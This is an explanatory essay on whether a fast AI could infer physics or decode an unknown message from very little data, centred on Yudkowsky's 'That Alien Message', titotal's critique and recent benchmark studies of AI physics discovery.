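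Erdil thinks throughput is the better measure of thinking power. He uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100. A model needs between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so a single chain running at 50 tokens a second does between 1/200 and 1/20 of the brain's arithmetic. By the same estimate, all of humanity does 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second, about as many as eight billion H100s. If AIs did orders of magnitude more than that, Erdil would agree that their thinking had become faster than ours in an important sense.

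I'd trust this comparison less than his calculation of token speed.

The figure for the brain includes everything the neurons do, and nobody knows how much of that a given thought requires. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person, using a tiny fraction of the brain's computation.

### Faster at the tasks it can do

Another commenter replied to Erdil that, in every case they knew of, once people got a machine to do a task at all, it did the task far faster than people could. Erdil objected that the size of this advantage varied widely, from ten or more orders of magnitude for computers multiplying whole numbers to only 1.3 for a language model writing text.

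He also had a counterexample from chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Home computers could have played at that level too, but only with vastly more time for each move than Kasparov had. They did not stay that slow for long. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on hardware that anyone could buy.

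The best evidence on current AI comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, which is well short of 100 times, or even 20. Much of the advantage comes from taking fewer actions, because agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up, so part of it reflects skill rather than speed.

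METR is better known for its time horizons, which people often mistake for a measure of speed or endurance. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve for each model to show how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In May 2026 METR had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that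 horizons on the original plot doubled every four months. All these horizons are measured in hours of human work, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would have the same horizon whether it finished a 16-hour task in three hours or in ten minutes.

A note by one of the researchers behind the time-horizon measure describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). Time horizons therefore do not measure throughput either. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each at the same time. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

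This matters to the stories because a fast captive must keep a long plan on course as well as think quickly. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon and runs a hundred times faster than a person. It would reach the end of a 16-hour task in about ten minutes. On longer tasks of the same kind it would fail more often than not, and more speed would only make it fail sooner. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 80,000 hours, a human working lifetime, in about four years. In its note, METR warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, since people usually do work of that length together and the test tasks are all self-contained.

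Time horizons are also an imperfect measure of AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that changing the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and in METR's earlier comparison they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

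Some work still depends on judgement that the models lack, and doing it faster than a person does not help if the results are useless. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The dog that thinks fast

Vinge saw this problem in 1993. To distinguish weak from strong superhumanity, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours. He added that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

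The example of a sped-up dog is a good argument that speed can't replace every other ability. It is a weaker argument about human minds, because people can build on earlier work by writing it down. A dog can't write or work through a proof, so its thousandth year would begin much like its first. But the human advantage doesn't settle whether some ideas are as far beyond a fast human as algebra is beyond a fast dog.

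Vinge's essay also describes one process, natural selection, in which time does make up for a lack of intelligence. Natural selection cannot think, and Vinge reckons that people solve many problems thousands of times faster. Yet over a very long time it produced both dogs and people by keeping what worked and discarding what did not. He argues that people got their advantage by trying things out in their heads instead of waiting for the world to test them. In this example, a better kind of thinking made problem-solving faster.

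Speed could also lead to higher-quality intelligence. Bostrom thinks that speed, collective and quality superintelligence could each eventually lead to the others, and *Superintelligence 5* describes the three as having the same "indirect reach". A fast dog could never rewire itself, but a fast AI researcher might spend its extra years designing a better mind. Whether it succeeded would depend on how hard the design problem was, which we can't infer from a high speed ratio.

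Yudkowsky's humans do not face the dog's difficulty, since they are already cleverer than the aliens. But they would have much less time if they ran only a hundred times faster than the aliens. The aliens' three days would give them 300 days, and each new grid would arrive half a second after the last instead of ten years. They would have to learn the alien physics mostly by getting more out of each grid.

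## How much can be learned from very little data

The speed ratio determines how long a mind can study a picture, but it doesn't change how much information the picture contains. Yudkowsky makes his boldest claim about learning from so little data in *That Alien Message*. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". If it saw how a blade of grass bends, it might guess general relativity from one frame.

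Whether Yudkowsky's claim is plausible depends on whether the superintelligence has to invent a theory, rank it highly or confirm it. Inventing a theory only means writing it down as a candidate. Ranking it highly means giving it a good share of the probability. Confirming it takes evidence that would have looked different if a rival theory were true. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, four years before the eclipse measurements that won over much of the world. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would invent the theory and give it a rank, which he leaves vague, but not that it would confirm the theory.

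### What one bit can do

Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by the length of a computer program. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2<sup>-K</sup>. A 10-bit hypothesis gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. As each bit of data arrives, the learner drops the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly. (Hypotheses that predict only probabilities lose weight gradually instead.)

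Yudkowsky's limit on a single bit follows from this. Suppose hypotheses holding a share *p* of the remaining weight predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. The learner sees a 1 with probability *p* and drops the share 1 − *p*. It sees a 0 with probability 1 − *p* and drops the share *p*. The expected share dropped is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a half and equals a half only when the weight is split evenly.

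Now take a billion equally likely hypotheses. A learner that halves the field with every bit needs 30 bits to get down to one. A clumsier learner that removes only a quarter per bit needs about 72, or 2.4 times as many. The factor stays at 2.4 however long the list is. Much worse learners still don't need much data:

| Share removed per bit | Bits needed for a billion hypotheses |
|---|---|
| A half | 30 |
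| A quarter | 72 |
| A tenth | 197 |
| A thousandth | 20,700 |

The last figure is 2.6 kilobytes, and one small uncompressed webcam picture holds about 350 times that. So a shortage of data can't explain why people took thousands of years to get from watching fruit fall to general relativity. Either the theory wasn't among the hypotheses they considered, or most of what they saw had no bearing on it. Yudkowsky puts more weight on the missing hypotheses, while his critics put more on the uninformative data.

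The same reasoning shows why Solomonoff induction learns so quickly. Suppose the learner always predicts the bit with more of the remaining weight behind it. Each mistake rules out the hypotheses that predicted the same bit, which held at least half of that weight. The true hypothesis started with weight 2<sup>-K</sup> and is never ruled out, so the learner can make at most K mistakes, however long it goes on. This guarantee covers only predictions, so if two theories predict the same bits, the learner may never find out which is true.

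This ideal learner has general relativity on its list before the first frame, but a real machine would have to find the theory. If it tried programs in order of length, a billion billion of them every second, then in all the time since the big bang it would have finished only those of up to about 117 bits, or fewer than fifteen characters of text. A real superintelligence would therefore need some way to find good candidates without trying every shorter program first.

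Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. A mind that had explored such mathematics for its own sake might have general relativity ready when the first video frame of the apple arrived. In that case, though, it would have learned little of the theory from the apple.

### Three frames of a falling apple

If a webcam records 30 frames a second and shows a scene one metre high in 480 rows of pixels, each pixel covers about two millimetres. The first two frames of a falling apple give its position and speed, and the third shows how much the speed has changed. If the apple has fallen distances *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>3</sub> in the three frames, the second difference *y*<sub>3</sub> − 2*y*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub> equals the acceleration times the square of the time between frames. That is 9.8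 × (1/30)<sup>2</sup> metres, or about 1.1 centimetres, which covers about five pixels.

Five pixels are enough to see that the apple is speeding up, but not that its acceleration is constant. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so testing this would take a fourth frame. The superintelligence also doesn't know the size of the apple or the time between frames, so it can't calculate the acceleration in metres per second squared.

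Relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of about *GM*/*Rc*<sup>2</sup>, or roughly one part in a billion, where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. A billionth of 1.1 centimetres is about a tenth of the width of an atom, and about 200 million times smaller than a pixel.

More frames would hardly help. If the software could locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, and the errors were purely random, it would need about 400 trillion measurements to detect a shift this small. At 30 measurements a second, that would take more than 400,000 years of footage. Even then, the superintelligence would have learned nothing about relativity, because a very slightly heavier Earth would produce the same shift under Newton's theory.

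For practical purposes, Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels in the frames of a falling apple. Bayes's rule says that the new odds between two theories are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the evidence. Here that ratio is one, so the odds don't change. If Einstein's theory takes ten more bits to write down than Newton's, the prior odds against it are about a thousand to one, and they are the same after the apple falls. The frames rule out theories in which apples hover, but they can't confirm relativity over Newton's theory.

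### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the apple claim in 2023. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would be enough to give Newton's law of gravity a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would be enough to give general relativity a fairly high one. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, though titotal says commenters seemed to read it the same way. titotal accepts that a lot can be learned from early frames, and that two pictures of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to suggest solid objects in three dimensions.

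But under Newton's law masses attract each other, and the video doesn't show this. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10<sup>-12</sup> newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds, and they would take a little over a day to meet. (titotal's figures are a tenth of a nanometre and five days, because of a slip that makes the acceleration ten times too small.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it. The breeze might also consistently push neighbouring apples together, so averaging over more videos would not remove its effect.

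The video looks like evidence against Newton. Two apples fall side by side at the same rate and don't approach each other. To explain this by attraction between masses, the superintelligence has to suppose that something off screen is about 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than an apple, with a centre millions of times further away than anything in view. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, would favour other theories. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or the pull depends on a hidden property like electric charge. Perhaps objects naturally accelerate, or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

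The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal. Einstein's route to general relativity started from the thought that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from the room's acceleration, so a mind that considered the spaceship would already have one of the theory's central ideas. That supports Yudkowsky's claim about invention, though it doesn't make the theory any easier to confirm.

Even a mind that guessed that masses attract each other would not know how the attraction varies with distance. It might fall off with the square of the distance, or the cube, or not at all. Over a one-metre drop the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million, far too little for a webcam to detect. The grass would not help either, because its shape depends on its density, mass and cell structure, all of which are unknown.

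titotal illustrated the article with a picture of an apple and one of grass, and asked readers to think about how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so any argument from those pixels to the true laws would have been mistaken about the world that produced them.

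titotal's general lesson is that a scientist has to isolate variables. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. To distinguish Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's, astronomers relied on a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and on the bending of starlight near the sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal thinks an AI could do this work far faster than people did, but it would still need the observations.

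### Short equations and long bridge rules

Some of titotal's readers replied that general relativity might be the simpler theory. An animator would model a falling apple with constant acceleration, which is quicker to compute than either Newton's theory or Einstein's. But under Solomonoff induction, a theory's simplicity depends on the length of its description, regardless of how long it takes to run. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and a mind fluent in curved geometry might find them as natural as we find straight lines. titotal answered that the equations become very long once you spell out their symbols, and that the theory looks natural only to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and special relativity.

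Solomonoff's theory can't settle this dispute. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Einstein's theory is short in a language with curved geometry built in. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. With enough evidence this difference stops mattering, but here the evidence doesn't distinguish the theories at all, so the choice of language could decide which theory ranks higher.

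Another reply is that a real picture records more than a fall, including shadows, reflections and perhaps a drop of water that bends the light. A mind that understood light might work out electromagnetism, and from there relativity. titotal objects that nobody can rebuild a full spectrum from a webcam image, because it stores only three numbers per pixel, measured through colour filters whose frequencies the viewer doesn't know.

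*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) lists what Einstein started from: the constant speed of light, the theory of electromagnetism, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The apple hints at the equivalence and perhaps, through its highlights and shadows, gives some clues about light.

Other readers who sympathised with Yudkowsky didn't defend the claim about three frames. His essay's point about wasted evidence would still hold if a superintelligence needed a day of varied video to do what took us centuries. titotal says that no real AI would have to work with only two pictures.

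Both sides mostly discuss laws of physics, but the learner has to predict pixels, so it also needs a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies how a world's laws produce the data an observer receives. Here the bridge rule has to cover a planet with an apple on it, a camera at a certain height and angle, a lens and a file format. It is probably far longer than the laws, and Solomonoff induction penalizes every bit of both equally. After three frames, it might well give more weight to a shorter hypothesis such as "a red patch moves down, by five more pixels each time", which doesn't include a planet or a camera.

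Nobody has measured the length of the deeper theory, but suppose that its laws take a kilobyte and its bridge rule, with all the local details, takes a megabyte. The whole hypothesis then starts with a weight of about 2<sup>-8,000,000</sup>. To overtake a short rival, it must describe the data in about eight million fewer bits. Three uncompressed frames contain 22 million bits, but most of those are either noise, which no theory predicts, or repetition, which the short rival also predicts.

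The deeper theory's advantage over the shallow one grows as the scenes become more varied, because its laws have to be stated only once to cover every scene, while the shallow theory needs a new rule for each. Twenty hours of falling apples would add much less to that advantage than one hour of apples, pendulums, tides and planets.

The grids in Yudkowsky's story are easier to interpret than a webcam video. They have no obvious noise, and the bridge rule seems to be little more than a projection and a number code, though someone still has to work out the code.

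An early objection to the story is that its humans already have a lifetime of rich data. The brilliant students see only 32 rows of a grid, or 64 kilobytes, but they have spent about twenty years looking at a three-dimensional world and have studied the physics of their own universe. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by arguing that mathematicians would have invented projections without ever seeing a solid object on a flat grid, and calculus without ever seeing a billiard ball accelerate. This is hard to test, because every mathematician has grown up among moving objects. An AI trained on human writing would also have a rich background, so the objection doesn't show that it would do worse than the students. But most of what it knew about physics would have come from its training rather than the few frames.

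### A network trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested whether a neural network that learns to predict motion also learns the law behind it. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting a star under Newton's law of gravity. They turned the positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

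The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had been using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with ten thousand solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. Five samples produced five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

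Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, because the models had certainly read about Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied.

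In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) traced the transformer's failure to the way Vafa's team had encoded positions. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented two neighbouring positions as no more related than two random words. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

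Their network now learned the geometry of orbits, but still not the force. When it had the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.998) and the force only roughly (about 0.9). When the researchers gave it only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough to predict the next one under Newton's law, just as two frames and a known acceleration are enough to predict the third frame of the apple.

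So both solutions fit the data, and the network's design determined which one it learned. In Solomonoff's terms, Liu and colleagues had changed the prior. But they knew that two positions would be enough because they already knew Newton's mechanics. They also knew which quantities to look for inside the network, which never produced an equation. The version that used more past positions and fitted ellipses made better predictions, so rewarding a learner only for prediction would not favor the solution based on force.

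### Systems that choose their own experiments

Newer studies let language models run experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, whereas Vafa's transformer could only observe. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 such worlds. A model places test particles, receives noisy records of their motion, and then submits a program and a written explanation. It passes only if the program predicts new motions with an error below 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models tested, passing 26% of the time on a single attempt and solving half the worlds at least once in five attempts.

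The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions. This resembles titotal's problem of the unseen Earth, where the explanation depends on something outside the picture. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gave worse explanations than Opus 4.7. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. They found that it often failed because it never considered the right kind of law.

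Zhang's test used the least data. A model reads ten to twelve everyday descriptions of how things behave in a strange world, works out the rules, and predicts what will happen in new situations. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in one that follows Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in an invented world with four kinds of phenomena. In that last world they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong, because they reverted to ordinary physics. A strong prior lets a learner manage with little data when the prior is right, but ordinary physics was the wrong prior for this test.

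Some models find a good law but fail to choose it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, took 118 problems from current research and, for one of their tests, hid a new variant of a published formula behind each. On a scale where 50 means finding the published form and 100 the complete new one, GPT-6 averaged 72, Claude Opus 5.5 59 and GPT-5.5 58. The researchers also scored the laws that models had considered along the way. Weaker models had proposed laws as good as those of the leading models, but they ranked them poorly and submitted worse ones.

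In the test closest to Yudkowsky's story, the models aren't told that there is anything to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models into simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where one physical law differed from ours. In one room, two balls rise when they come close together. The models could push and throw things, build instruments and follow up whatever they liked for up to 100 turns. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and backed it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

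Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law just as often, in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had enough supporting evidence. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported almost everything it reported, but it often stopped before it had the whole law. Telling it that the physics might be altered, and giving it a clue, raised its rate to 28.6%. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no real difference, because it usually stopped after about 40. When the researchers didn't let it build instruments, its rate fell to 4.8%, as titotal's argument about isolating variables would predict.

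These results partly reflect that the models got much less out of their data than they could have. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a small Gemini model failed on two sets of problems because it misread or made up results, or tried too narrow a range of ideas. In about a quarter of the failures, it noticed that the evidence contradicted its hypothesis and kept the hypothesis anyway. Yu and colleagues then made models keep a running record of the evidence for and against each hypothesis, compare four candidates before picking one, and check the whole record before answering. With the same experimental budget, this cut the prediction error in Wiemann's worlds by up to 94% compared with the best alternative method.

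The number of measurements can also be very small. NewtonBench, described in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), is a set of 324 problems based on familiar laws that its makers altered so that models can't answer from memory. For instance, the force of gravity might fall off with the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. In *Explore, Then Commit* (2026), Mandve and Fernando tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, on 12 kinds of problem from this set. On its own, GPT-4.1 took 43 measurements per problem and found the law 38% of the time. With a program that planned the measurements and ran some standard calculations, it took 9 measurements per problem and found the law 43% of the time.

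The planning program limited how many measurements the model could take at once, so part of the saving came from that rule. Some versions of the program chose measurements on which the candidate laws disagreed, which should bring each result closer to the ideal of splitting the candidates evenly. Random measurements did about as well, but with only two runs per problem, the study could have missed a modest difference.

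Finding a law of physics from nine measurements supports Yudkowsky to some extent. But the measurements had no noise, the problem specified which quantities mattered, and the model could set each of them freely. titotal objects that, in Yudkowsky's apple example, a webcam offers none of these advantages.

### People and machines on the same data

Direct comparisons between people and machines are rare, because today's models were trained on accounts of the discoveries that would make good tests. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Panchekha avoided this problem by disguising Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, which Kepler worked out from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. Panchekha simulated 30 years of daily observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star. There were about 15,000 in all, many times more than Tycho had, and they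 were about ten times more accurate. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment and had a simple, almost geometrical explanation.

The model worked for 67 minutes. It found that the data repeated in regular cycles, tried circles upon circles as ancient astronomers had, and at one point considered the sum of two circular motions, which amounts to planets going round the sun. It never tried the sum of two ellipses. When Panchekha gave it that answer, it checked for another 41 minutes and concluded that the data supported the answer better than its own theory. The model could rank the right hypothesis highly once it was given, but had not come up with it.

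Kepler did better with fewer and worse data, but he spent years on the problem and knew he was looking at planets. Panchekha suspects that hiding that the numbers were directions in the sky may have made the task too hard. The result also comes from a single attempt by one model.

Another way to stop a model from remembering the answer is to train it only on old text. Zhang describes a test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2026. An AI would get everything people knew before 1911 and would have to come up with general relativity by itself. It would have much more to work with than in Yudkowsky's apple example, including electromagnetism, special relativity and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

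A small project has tried something similar with the physics of around 1900. Its developers trained a language model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about results that classical physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. A person reading four words a second for eight hours a day would need between 200 and 400 years to read that much text, depending on how many words each token represents. Einstein had read far less when he explained the photoelectric effect in 1905, but he also had 26 years of experience seeing and handling things, which the model lacked.

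## Can an unknown message be decoded

In the experiments on learning physics, the data came in a format the learner could already interpret. Zhang's models took English descriptions as input, and Panchekha gave ChatGPT ordinary numbers. The humans in *That Alien Message* start with only bits and have to work out that the bits contain numbers. People have set each other puzzles like this since the 1960s, and AI systems have recently begun to try them.

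How well these attempts go depends largely on whether the sender wrote for strangers. A message for strangers can start with easy material that teaches the reader its code, whereas a file in an arbitrary format, such as a saved video game, only has to be readable by the program that wrote it. The answer also depends on what counts as success. Someone who finds that a string of bits forms rows of 512 cells has recovered its structure, but recovering part of its meaning requires a further step, such as finding that the cells show a rock.

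The signal in the story falls somewhere in between. The aliens send it on purpose and want to teach humanity a word, but they send pictures in their own format, with no lesson on how to read them.

### Messages written for strangers

The astronomer Frank Drake ran one of the first tests. After a 1961 meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, he composed a 551-bit message and mailed it to the nine other attendees. Science Focus' *Alien contact* quotes his covering note, which said only that this was a hypothetical message from space and asked what it meant. Since 551 is 19 × 29, and both are prime, the bits fill a rectangle in only two ways. Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* describes a picture that includes a human, the solar system, and atoms of carbon and oxygen.

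The nine had thought about such messages more than almost anyone, but only one of them, the engineer Bernard Oliver, worked this one out. He replied with a coded picture of a martini glass containing an olive. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, Heller (2017) adds that Oliver had clearly seen that the bits formed an image, but that even an educated person could hardly have interpreted it. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers sent Drake a successful solution.

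In *Testing SETI Message Designs*, Busch and Reddick (2009) had much more success with a longer message designed to teach its own language. Michael Busch, a planetary scientist at Caltech, wrote it in blocks of eight digits from 0 to 3. It held about 75,000 bits of content, which he repeated about three times on average. Rachel Reddick, a physicist at Stanford, received it with the first 10–20% missing and some later gaps, as if her telescope had picked it up partway through.

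Reddick noticed that two blocks, 00000000 and 00010000, were far more common than the rest and appeared almost equally often. 00010000 often came right before 00000000, but never right after it. She concluded that they were brackets, because a closing bracket often comes just before the next opening one, while nobody writes an empty pair. Some of the bracketed statements had the same block on both sides of a symbol, so that symbol had to mean "equals". From other statements she worked out "does not equal", whole numbers, arithmetic, and eventually π and the square root of minus one.

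She found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Busch had used numbers that are the same in any units, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,836. Once she recognised these, she could read his descriptions of the atoms, the Sun and the planets, including one with an atmosphere rich in oxygen. The decoding took her about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper. Five undergraduates also tried the message for up to an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of those also found the equals sign and the notation for whole numbers.

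Reddick knew in advance that the message wasn't a picture, and she sped up the decoding by recognising the formula for water and the composition of the Sun. She and Busch also had similar scientific training, so a way of writing a formula that seemed obvious to him was likely to seem obvious to her.

In April 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted a mock alien message of 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook and asked the general public to decode it. The bits formed seven pages, which began with counting and prime numbers and went on to pictures of an alien, its transmitter and its home. The first correct solution came the next day, and by the deadline in June he had 66, about half of them independent. On 7 May a solution leaked online and Heller published his hints. Before then, only 9 of 146 submissions were correct, though the 146 include questions and requests for help. Heller had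 also told people what to look for by asking them for the alien's height and lifespan. He doubts that anyone on Earth can run a truly blind test, because modern communications have left no two technological cultures independent of each other.

### A contest to test the story

In the summer of 2022, members of LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message*, argued about whether the decoding in the essay was realistic. To test it, one of them posted a file of 134,080 bits, with a backstory about a friend at NASA who had received it from space. He gave the forum two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, and anyone could help.

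The file contained 2,095 numbers, produced by a short program from the first three: 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step the program takes the next two numbers in the list, *x* and *y*:

- If either is larger than 2 in size, it adds *x*/2 to the end of the list and moves along one place.
- Otherwise it adds *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* to the end, and moves along two places.

So 1.3 and 2.1 give 0.65, because 2.1 is too large. Then 2.1 and −0.5 give 1.05, and −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

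Participants first looked for repetition in the bits. When they cut the file into blocks of 64 bits, bits matched those in the same position one block earlier 68% of the time, a weaker repetition than in Yudkowsky's story. Every eighth byte was nearly always one of four values. This suggested double-precision floating point, the standard way for computers to store numbers with a fractional part. When the file was read this way, all the numbers lay between about −4 and 4.2, and the first few were short decimals.

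Others saw that many numbers were followed by their own negatives, and that blocks far apart in the file resembled each other. Similar blocks often came in pairs, with the earlier block about 73% as far into the file as the later one, so the program had to be referring back to earlier numbers. One participant then noticed that some numbers were exactly half of an earlier one, and found the other formulas by experimenting. His program reproduced the file bit for bit two days after the contest began.

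The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but thought he had made the puzzle too easy. He had used a standard human format, which participants could recognise rather than work out. Some had at first rejected the idea that it was this format because aliens would not use it, and he regretted that the backstory had misled them. The file was also complete. Each number depended on at most two others, both in the file, whereas a scientist usually measures a small part of a much larger system. The apple video is not complete in this way, because the Earth that pulls on the apple is mostly off screen.

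He then posted *Challenge*, a much harder puzzle. Its program was about as short as the solution to the first and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run on his laptop. He wrote that he would be shocked if anyone solved it, and that he meant it partly to show how hard it is for people to work out even fairly simple programs from their output. By May 2024, no one had posted a solution in the discussion under the puzzle. This is only weak evidence that the puzzle was too hard, because one commenter thought many people had used up their effort and interest on the first contest.

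The two contests show that a short program can produce a file that is easy to decode or one that is nearly impossible. Solomonoff induction would treat the two files about equally, since it weighs programs only by length. A real solver has to find regularities that point to the program, and a program that does a lot of computation between outputs can leave very few. The organiser's extreme example was a cryptographic random-number generator, whose output looks like noise to anyone without the key.

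### Pressure readings and camera files

The commenter whose doubts had prompted the contest was not impressed by the result. Drawing on experience of reverse engineering (working out how a system operates from the outside), he doubted that anyone could decode a single file in an arbitrary format. He had never denied that people could decode a file in a familiar format or one designed for decoding. After a weekend of thought, he was also sure that a sender could write a message that assumed very little about its reader.

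His opponent in the argument had suggested a file of 1,209,600 bytes, holding two weeks of pressure readings from the Hubble Space Telescope, one byte per second and all zeros. The critic pointed out that the file could equally be:

- 604,800 readings from each of two sensors, where one is a backup for the other;
- 302,400 readings of four bytes each;
- 241,920 records, each with a four-byte time and a one-byte reading.

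The readings could be in kilopascals, pounds per square inch or atmospheres. They could also be raw voltages that mean nothing without the sensor's data sheet.

An all-zero file makes his case look stronger than it is, because the file has no variation to study. In a file of real measurements, a clock value would increase by the same amount in every record. A four-byte number that changed slowly would have one byte that varied a lot and another that hardly changed. A patient reader could probably work out the layout from such clues. Units are harder to work out but matter less for physics, since a law that relates one pressure to another has the same form in any units. The reader could not learn from the numbers alone that they were pressure readings from a space telescope.

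His other example was a raw camera file, which stores the sensor's readings before the camera turns them into a picture. A typical sensor has a grid of red, green and blue detectors, with twice as many green ones as red or blue, and software has to combine readings from neighbouring detectors to get the colour at each point. Some detectors at the edge of the grid aren't part of the picture. He thought a reader who knew none of this would find the file nearly impossible to decode, and that an ordinary uncompressed picture would be much easier.

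His opponent expected the reverse, because a raw file contains more information and thousands of nearly identical detectors side by side leave a regular pattern in the data. He proposed that a fair test use a file whose layout closely followed the physical process that recorded it. The grids in Yudkowsky's story fit this description well.

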